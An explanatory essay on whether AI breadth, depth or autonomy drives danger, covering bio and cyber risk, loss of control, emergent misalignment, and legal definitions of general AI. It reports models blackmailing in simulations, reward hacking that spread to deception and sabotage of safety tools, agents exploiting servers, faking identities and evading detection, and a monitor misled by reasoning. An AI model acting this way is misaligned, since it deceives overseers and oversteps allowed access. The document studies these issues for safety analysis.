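Skill is not the only barrier to a biological attack, because very few people who could carry one out want to. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

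That is reassuring about experts, but less so about AI that widens access. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack if they were able to. A group of 10,000 new graduates would probably include no such person, while 100 million people with the same ability would include about 100. Jones compares this to nuclear weapons, which are manageable because they are so rare.

### Cyberattack: a chain that general models can finish

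General-purpose models now lead in cyberattack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that their hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, not of training for attacks. A company that makes its model better at programming therefore also makes it better at hacking. This is one way breadth matters even for a danger that a narrow system could pose in principle.

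Breaking into a company network takes a long sequence of steps, 32 in one of AISI's simulations. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average, but AISI reports that it finished all 32 in only 3 of 10 attempts. If a model gets past each step 96% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish all 32 only 27% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and anyone who counts only completed attacks will get little warning of that change.

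In December, AISI reported that two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without human help in every completed run (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)).

The test left out several steps of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result is not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI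 as saying that a real attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace the people watching it.

The skills the models used, such as cryptography and knowledge of operating systems, all belong to computing. An attack like this requires breadth within one field, much as automated software research would. A system could have that breadth while being useless at law or medicine.

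OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability covers both kinds of danger. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, which mainly requires depth. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a single high-level goal, which requires breadth within computing and a lot of autonomy. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level.

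Recent real attacks have been less sophisticated. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

Persistence can make a large difference without any improvement in skill. In the earlier example of five steps with a 30% chance of success each, allowing five tries at every step raises the chance of passing each one to 83%, and the chance of completing the project from 0.24% to 40%. A program can make thousands of attempts on a computer network for very little money, while each attempt in a laboratory uses up materials and weeks of work, and may attract attention. Autonomy has therefore changed cyberattacks sooner than biology.

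These abilities do not stay rare for long. AISI tested openly downloadable models and found that two recent ones matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this finding does not show that open models will match the latest jumps as quickly.

### Harm from systems with no breadth at all

A narrow system can still be dangerous. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, flooded the stock market with unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program needed no skill besides trading to cause this loss, because Knight had already given it money, a connection to the exchanges, and permission to act without asking anyone.

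Narrow systems built separately can also fail together if they respond to one another. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes, though prices mostly recovered the same day. Different firms had built the trading programs, but the programs were all reacting to the same falling prices.

A narrow system can also do harm through misuse. Within hours, researchers turned a drug-discovery model into one that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. Making any of them would still have taken the other steps in the five-step table, so such a list would be far more useful to a state with chemists and laboratories than to a lone novice.

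### Breadth, depth or autonomy?

The ratings below are judgements, and most of the dangers have more than one cause.

| Danger | Main driver | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A trading program runs out of control | Autonomy | It acts faster than people can stop it, and needs little skill to do damage |
| A medical scanner misses a disease | Too little depth | Doctors rely on the one thing it does |
| A biological design tool helps a state or an expert group | Depth | The users can already do the other steps |
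| A chatbot helps novices misuse biology | Breadth | Novices need help with many steps, and physical work still stops most of them |
| A general model runs specialised biological tools for a novice | Breadth and depth | One supplies the missing expertise and the other raises the limit |
| AI finds an unknown flaw in important software | Depth | One discovery can expose every organisation that uses the software |
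| AI attacks known weaknesses at thousands of organisations | Autonomy | Cheap, repeated attempts make up for ordinary skill |
| AI takes over a whole network from a single instruction | Autonomy, with breadth inside computing | Every step has to work, with nobody to help |
| One faulty model fails at thousands of firms | Breadth | Many kinds of business rely on the same system |
| People lose control of an AI system | Autonomy and depth, perhaps breadth | It has to act against their wishes and get past their attempts to stop it |

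## Does breadth make an AI system harder to keep under control?

People lose control of an AI system when they oppose what it is doing but can no longer correct or stop it. Song and colleagues define control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Knight Capital's runaway trading program did nothing to interfere with monitoring or intervention. A system that could hide its actions, or find another way when someone blocked it, would be much harder to stop.

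### From a bad goal to a loss of control

If a mistake in a chess engine's scoring made it try to capture as many pieces as possible instead of winning, it would lose many games. The mistake would affect only its games, because the engine can only choose moves. It has no information about its developers or that it is a program they can shut down.

A general system with a bad goal could cause more trouble:

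1. Developers train it with a score that only roughly matches what they want, so it ends up pursuing something slightly different.
2. People let it work for hours without approving each step.
3. It meets an obstacle. Because it has learned about computers, people and its own situation, it can look for means outside its task.
4. People notice and block one of those means, but it has others.
5. Correction or shutdown would stop it from finishing, so it has a reason to avoid them too.

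Narrow and general systems can both have bad goals and no supervision. Breadth starts to matter when a system meets an obstacle, because a general system may have more ways around it. A losing chess engine can only look for a better move, while a general system might look for a fault in the software that runs the game.

Having many possible means also makes a system harder to contain. Suppose people block each means with 95% reliability and their mistakes are independent.

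| Means available to the system | Chance that people miss at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Breadth gives a system more of these means, while greater depth would make it better at using each one and greater autonomy would give it more time to try them. The table probably overstates the danger, though, because a single precaution can block many of them. Without an internet connection, for example, a system can't send emails, open accounts or reach other people's computers.

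### Would most goals favour staying switched on?

The last step in the argument is older than language models. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both make success more likely. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

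*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves versions of this claim for simplified environments. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while a system that keeps running can choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for a given goal, staying on is better for nine goals in ten. If the system can choose among 999 others, staying on is better for 999 goals in 1,000. A broader system can usually bring about more outcomes, so the argument gets stronger as breadth increases. It doesn't apply to a chess engine, because none of the engine's moves can affect whether it is shut down.

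The argument is weakest in its assumption about goals, because developers do not pick goals at random, and one such as "answer this question and then stop" gives a system very little reason to stay on. Aguirre expects superhuman AI to have every incentive to improve itself further unless people specifically prevent it, but whether it does depends on the goals it learned in training.

Researchers have seen something like self-preservation in simulations. In 2025, Anthropic tested leading models in fictional workplaces and found that they sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, and often disobeyed direct commands not to take them. At the time, Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use.

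According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later said it believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. This explanation has little to do with counting outcomes. If it is right, Claude was copying a familiar character rather than working out that shutdown would obstruct its goals. That would still be an effect of breadth, since a model that learns from nearly everything people write also learns from their stories about rebellious machines, but it is a much easier problem to fix. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way in the original tests, although it has since described other simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

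### When one bad lesson spreads

Retraining a general model on one task can change how it behaves on many others, whereas a chess engine retrained on bad moves would only get worse at chess.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, which they called "emergent misalignment". They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The prompts in these examples did not ask for flawed code. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for wiping out humanity.

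Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the effect spread because the eight questions were a selection.

A control model trained on secure code did not show the effect. The bad behaviour also largely disappeared when the researchers presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, so the difference seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

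Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even some harmless-looking data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the most systematic comparison, training eight openly available models on each of 13 sets of examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any question on the same subject as the training. On their scale, 0 means the training made no difference and 1 means the model became as bad as the test can record.

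| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.00 |

For 12 of the 13 sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls scored close to zero. So the change came from the bad examples rather than from retraining alone.

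All eight models are general-purpose, but their scores range from almost nothing to more than half the scale, with no clear link to size. Breadth makes this kind of spread possible but evidently doesn't guarantee it. The two newest models scored lowest, though Qwen3.8's result may be due to its unusual design, which let the training method change only part of the network. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Each result also comes from a single training run. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, so the original GPT-4o result does not carry over to every model.

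### Why would it spread?

The leading explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker, because their training text comes from many kinds of people, and that training on harmful examples may strengthen the imitation of a reckless or malicious one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two findings that fit this. One group of researchers found features inside a model that correspond to a misaligned persona, and could turn the bad behaviour up or down by changing them. Another found that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for training to settle on than behaving badly only on the task in the examples.

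*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code instead wears away the good behaviour that developers had added. Both processes could happen at once.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation directly. In a model that had not yet had any bad training, Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity common to reckless speakers across four unrelated subjects. Bad training normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the pattern throughout that training reduced the figure to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without any bad training made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

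This is good evidence that the pattern matters, at least in the one model Nadaf studied. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could teach one without the other. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the security-course version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

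A company that retrains a general model for one job should also check how the model behaves on other jobs, whereas a company that retrains a chess engine only needs to check how it plays chess.

### Learning to cheat on tests

Hardly anyone trains a model on insecure code on purpose, but developers can teach a model bad behavior by accident. They often reward models during training for passing automated tests, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

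IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. The company trained an experimental model on real coding exercises from the development of Claude. The model learned to game the tests, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. A separate study that Domingues and colleagues cite found that reward hacking on harmless tasks spread to other bad behaviour in a similar way.

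Anthropic's researchers also found that most of the spread stopped when they told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it no longer became deceptive elsewhere. Like the security-course control, this suggests that the model generalizes more from what an act implies about the kind of assistant that would do it than from the act itself.

### What Claude did on real websites

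In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in one of Claude's own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal.

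*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model got an error while using a university's online analysis tool, then found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. A program built only for that calculation would have stopped at the error message, so this is a real, if minor, example of a general system going beyond its task to find a way to finish it.

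The false police tip is weaker evidence, because a much simpler program could have made the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude seemed to be making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, and that its instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

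Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The report does not measure how often other companies' agents behave like this, and it does not compare general systems with narrow ones. The models were broad, skilled and autonomous, and they had internet access, so the report can't show which of these mattered most.

An earlier incident is more relevant to breadth. In August, AISI reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, besides using technical methods, models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to people,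 which a system that could only find software flaws could not have done.

None of this amounts to a loss of control. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The most serious incident does show the problem of having many means, because when one way of registering an account failed, the model kept looking until it found another. But these reports show no sign of a model trying to gain resources for later or to resist shutdown.

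### Is the cause breadth or access?

One objection is that these incidents resulted from the models' autonomy and access rather than their breadth. All of them needed an internet connection, which some of the models had only by mistake. Anthropic believes the four incidents in its September assessment would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models in those exercises had also worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. On this view, a narrow program with enough autonomy and access would be just as dangerous, as Knight Capital's was.

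That is right about what allowed the harm, but people give general systems more access *because* they are general. A Waymo car needs its sensors, steering and brakes, and nobody has a reason to connect it to an email account. An assistant that might have to book a flight, correct a spreadsheet or follow up on an unpaid bill is far more useful with a browser, a mailbox and the user's files. Security engineers usually try to give a program only the permissions its job requires, but that is difficult when nobody has specified its jobs in advance.

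A general-purpose model can still be given limited access. A company can grant permissions for one task at a time and require approval before anything irreversible, such as submitting a form. Anthropic also has tools that detect and block unintended actions, and in its tests they stopped every case in the October report. That is encouraging, though Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools.

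### Does understanding people make a model safer?

Another objection is that breadth helps with the first step, the badly chosen goal. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program had no concept of a race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing. A modern language model told to win would almost certainly understand that it should reach the finish line without sinking the other boats.

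This is a big advantage, and it weakens older arguments about machines that follow orders too literally. But a model can understand what people want and still not do it. In one of the September incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

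The models' understanding of their situation did affect their behaviour when the evidence was clear. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

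The benefits of good training can also spread to tasks it did not cover. Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good behaviour made its models reason more honestly about evidence on a test that was not part of the training. However, the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is now extending this training from coding to web search and computer use, which suggests that good behaviour does not carry over reliably from one kind of work to another.

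### Control through deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate puts too much weight on what a model is like and too little on how people use it. They distinguish capability from power. A model can be extremely capable and still have no power over a hospital or an electricity grid until someone gives it that power.

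Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to trust AI systems with important work, as they have been with other technologies. A system would have to prove itself in less important work first, and one that misread instructions or lacked common sense would fail there. Organisations also have many ways to keep control besides approving every action, including audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

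Their argument is strong against the idea that a machine could go straight from the laboratory to running the world. It also fits the evidence so far, since cutting off internet access would have prevented most of the harm in the incidents above. The argument does not depend on the system being narrow.

But it relies heavily on track records, and a year of handling invoices well is weak evidence about how a general assistant will negotiate a contract. A record from tests may also mislead. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

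Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that one kind of AI monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious of the September incidents because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the model was in a simulation. The company's newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. General models, unlike chess engines, produce explanations as part of their ordinary work, and some of those explanations are wrong and can mislead a monitor.

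Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards also best suit a bank or hospital that buys a finished product. All the real incidents described here happened before that stage, in tests or in an AI company's own use. The newest models have no track record then, and testers often turn the safeguards off to see what a model can do. If people are to keep control through how they deploy AI, that control has to start with testing and internal use.

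## How do laws decide which systems are general, and do they catch the right ones?

Laws on AI began by regulating uses. The European Commission's original 2021 draft of the EU AI Act listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and marking exams, and set rules for anyone selling AI for those purposes. This approach suits a narrow product such as a CV screener, whose maker knows what employers will use it for.

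A general model has no single use to regulate. The same model might screen CVs at one firm, write adverts at another and fix software at a third, without its developer knowing about any of these uses. The firm screening CVs can't make up for the developer's lack of knowledge on its own, because it didn't choose the model's training data and usually can't inspect it. ChatGPT came out while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The final version, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for companies that make general models, so it has to define "general".

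### The EU's test

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks, or how well the model must do them. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials conclude that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible. They use a stand-in with two parts:

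- The developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train the model.
- The model can generate language, including code and speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training text, and then by six. For a billion parameters and 17 trillion pieces of text, the result is about 10²³.

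The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations. It raised the figure because the smallest models used to set it came from academics and non-profits, who had built them only for research. The new threshold is still approximate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight reference models took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, so at least one falls below the threshold.

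The condition about outputs does more to separate general from narrow models. The European Commission reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It acknowledges that image and video generators usually do less, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. Morris and colleagues classify DALL-E 2, an image generator, as narrow, so the EU counts as general some models that researchers would call narrow.

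The Commission's examples show how the test works. Each of these models took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Meets both conditions? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Handle a broad range of text | yes | general-purpose |
| Transcribe speech | yes | not general-purpose |
| Make music from lyrics | yes | not general-purpose |
| Sharpen images | yes | not general-purpose |
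| Play chess | no, wrong kind of output | not general-purpose |
| Model the weather | no, wrong kind of output | not general-purpose |

The chess and weather models fail the test. The transcription model passes because it produces text, and is excluded only because the Commission makes an exception for models that meet both conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission also counts a model as general-purpose if it misses one condition but is clearly versatile. The final decision therefore depends on the range of tasks a model can do, even though the Commission wanted to avoid having to list tasks. A chess model is easy to classify this way, but a model that transcribes, translates and summarises meetings and drafts the follow-up emails would be much harder.

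The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip the documentation. None of these duties involves testing the model for danger.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria that include its autonomy and number of users, but only if the model is general-purpose.

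These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

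### California's law and the 2023 executive order

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also combines generality with compute. It covers a model if the developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it "for generality of output", made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The design condition depends on what the developer intended, whereas the EU's test depends on what the model can do.

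Developers of such models must publish a report for each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the model inside the company. Covering internal use matters because the incidents with Claude on real websites happened in tests and internal use. The EU's definition, by contrast, leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they go on sale.

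President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because biological models can be dangerous with far less computing than a chatbot needs. The order was unusual in setting a stricter limit for a kind of narrow AI than for general models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

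### A ban on superintelligence

The other rules attach duties to general models, whereas a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban some AI systems altogether. Its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included any system that could overthrow the government or otherwise disempower humanity.

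Most definitions of AGI require more than matching people at a broad range of tasks. The leading models of September 2026 arguably already met this lower standard, since they could match people at programming, mathematics, translation and much office writing.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September uses a stricter definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the new wording, which covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and the part about disempowering humanity remains. This probably excludes today's models, the best of which still falls short of paid freelancers on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the wording doesn't specify which humans to compare them with, and beating the median adult in most domains is far easier than beating the best expert in each.

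But the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which could matter much more. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, whether inside or outside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

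Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the models that leading AI companies are developing now. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who state in their press release that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

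Whether current models "automate" AI research depends on how much of it they have to do. Epoch AI's test of AI research showed that they can't do the whole process, but a good coding assistant qualifies if any substantial part is enough. A court would have to choose between these readings, with prison sentences of up to 20 years at stake. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. Including recklessness is a problem for developers because no amount of testing can prove that a general model lacks a capability.

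None of the traits that Reason and Roll Call describe requires breadth, and a narrow program that designs pathogens would have one of them. The bill's sponsors also emphasize autonomy in their reasons for it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and went undetected for nearly two weeks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this happened during a safety exercise, and the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A ban on AI that exceeds people in most domains would probably not have covered those agents, but a ban on specific abilities such as hacking might have.

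The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI.

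The bill was still in committee in November. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. That would regulate a single ability, and lawmakers would not have to define superintelligence, though they would still have to define "automate".

### Four systems under four rules

A good rule should catch dangerous systems without burdening harmless ones. The table applies each rule to a leading chatbot, a large biological model, a small general model that learned from a larger one, and a CV screener built on the leading chatbot's model. Entries for the Sanders–Casar bill rely on its reported wording, and court rulings could change some entries in the table.

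| System | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | 2023 order (revoked) | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | general-purpose, with systemic risk | covered | covered | paused, perhaps banned |
| Large biological model | not covered | not covered | covered | banned if it helps design weapons |
| Small model taught by a large one | general-purpose, usually without safety duties | not covered | not covered | not paused, but banned if it has a listed trait |
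| CV screener on a general model | rules for the model and for hiring | rules for the model only | rules for the model only | perhaps banned along with the model |

The chatbot is easy to classify. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models, but the leading models of late 2026 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations, and probably more than 10²⁶.

The EU handles the CV screener best, because it kept its rules about uses when it added rules about models. The model's developer has to document it, and the screener's maker has to meet the requirements for AI used in hiring. If the screener's maker retrains the model, it normally takes on the duties of a model developer only when the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute. This spares thousands of small firms those duties, but the threshold is high, given that Betley and colleagues changed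 GPT-4o's behaviour with a tiny fraction of its original training.

The Sanders–Casar bill's effect on a firm that uses AI only to rank job applicants depends on whether "system" includes the underlying model. If it does, the firm could be breaking the law because the model it rents is also good at AI research.

The clearest gap in coverage is Evo 2, the biological model, which works on DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. But it falls outside the EU's definition because it generates DNA rather than language and does a fairly narrow set of tasks, so the Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk either. The Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research. SB 53 doesn't cover Evo 2 because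 the model is too small and not general enough.

The 2023 order would have covered Evo 2, but its biological threshold had gaps too. The first Evo model took only about 10²² operations to train, a tenth of that threshold, and researchers have used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The threshold also wouldn't have applied to the drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules, because that model wasn't trained mainly on biological sequences. Nor does compute measure what is in the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, which made the model safer but didn't bring it below the threshold.

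### When a small model learns from a large one

Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek's large reasoning model, R1, had helped to produce. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's commercial model o1-mini scored 63.6%.

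By the rule of thumb, Alibaba's original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's extra training made the small model much better at reasoning but added only about 0.1% to that total, even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice. The Act's recitals also count the computing that produces artificial training data, but including it would hardly change the total.

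In the EU such a model counts as general-purpose but falls below the threshold for systemic risk. If its developer releases it under a free licence, the only remaining duties concern copyright and the summary of training data. Smaller models can avoid being classed as general-purpose at all. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion pieces of text takes 9 × 10²² operations, just under the EU's first threshold.

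This gap is less serious than it looks for some dangers, because small models store fewer facts and tend to do worse on obscure subjects. It is more serious for dangers that depend on reasoning or persistence, such as automated hacking, especially since small models are cheap to run in large numbers. The Commission could designate a worrying small model, but only after someone had noticed it.

### Why regulators count operations anyway

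The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It uses compute because this combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Many companies have to work out whether the law applies to them, so the Commission wanted a test that was inexpensive to apply.

Before training starts, a company also knows roughly how much compute it will use. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, so a regulator that relies on compute can learn about it months earlier.

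More compute also costs more money, which keeps the heaviest duties away from small firms. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Rules that use the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 | EU test for general-purpose models; 2023 order for biological models |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | EU presumption of systemic risk; Sanders–Casar pause |
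| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | SB 53; 2023 order for other models |

Although these sums leave out staff, data and failed experiments, they show that a university department could afford to cross the lowest threshold, but only a well-funded company could afford to cross the highest.

Compute is a useful measure of breadth only among models of the same kind. Among language models, more compute usually means a broader and more skilled model, but a chess program and a chatbot can use the same amount. The EU therefore added a condition about outputs, and California added conditions about data and design. The LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summary describes a 2025 US Senate bill that has no such condition and defines an "advanced" system purely by 10²⁶ operations, so a large enough chess program would count.

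Fixed thresholds also go out of date in two ways. Chips get cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, compared with only a few when the EU's negotiators settled on that figure in late 2023. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. Training compute also leaves out the extra computing that a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

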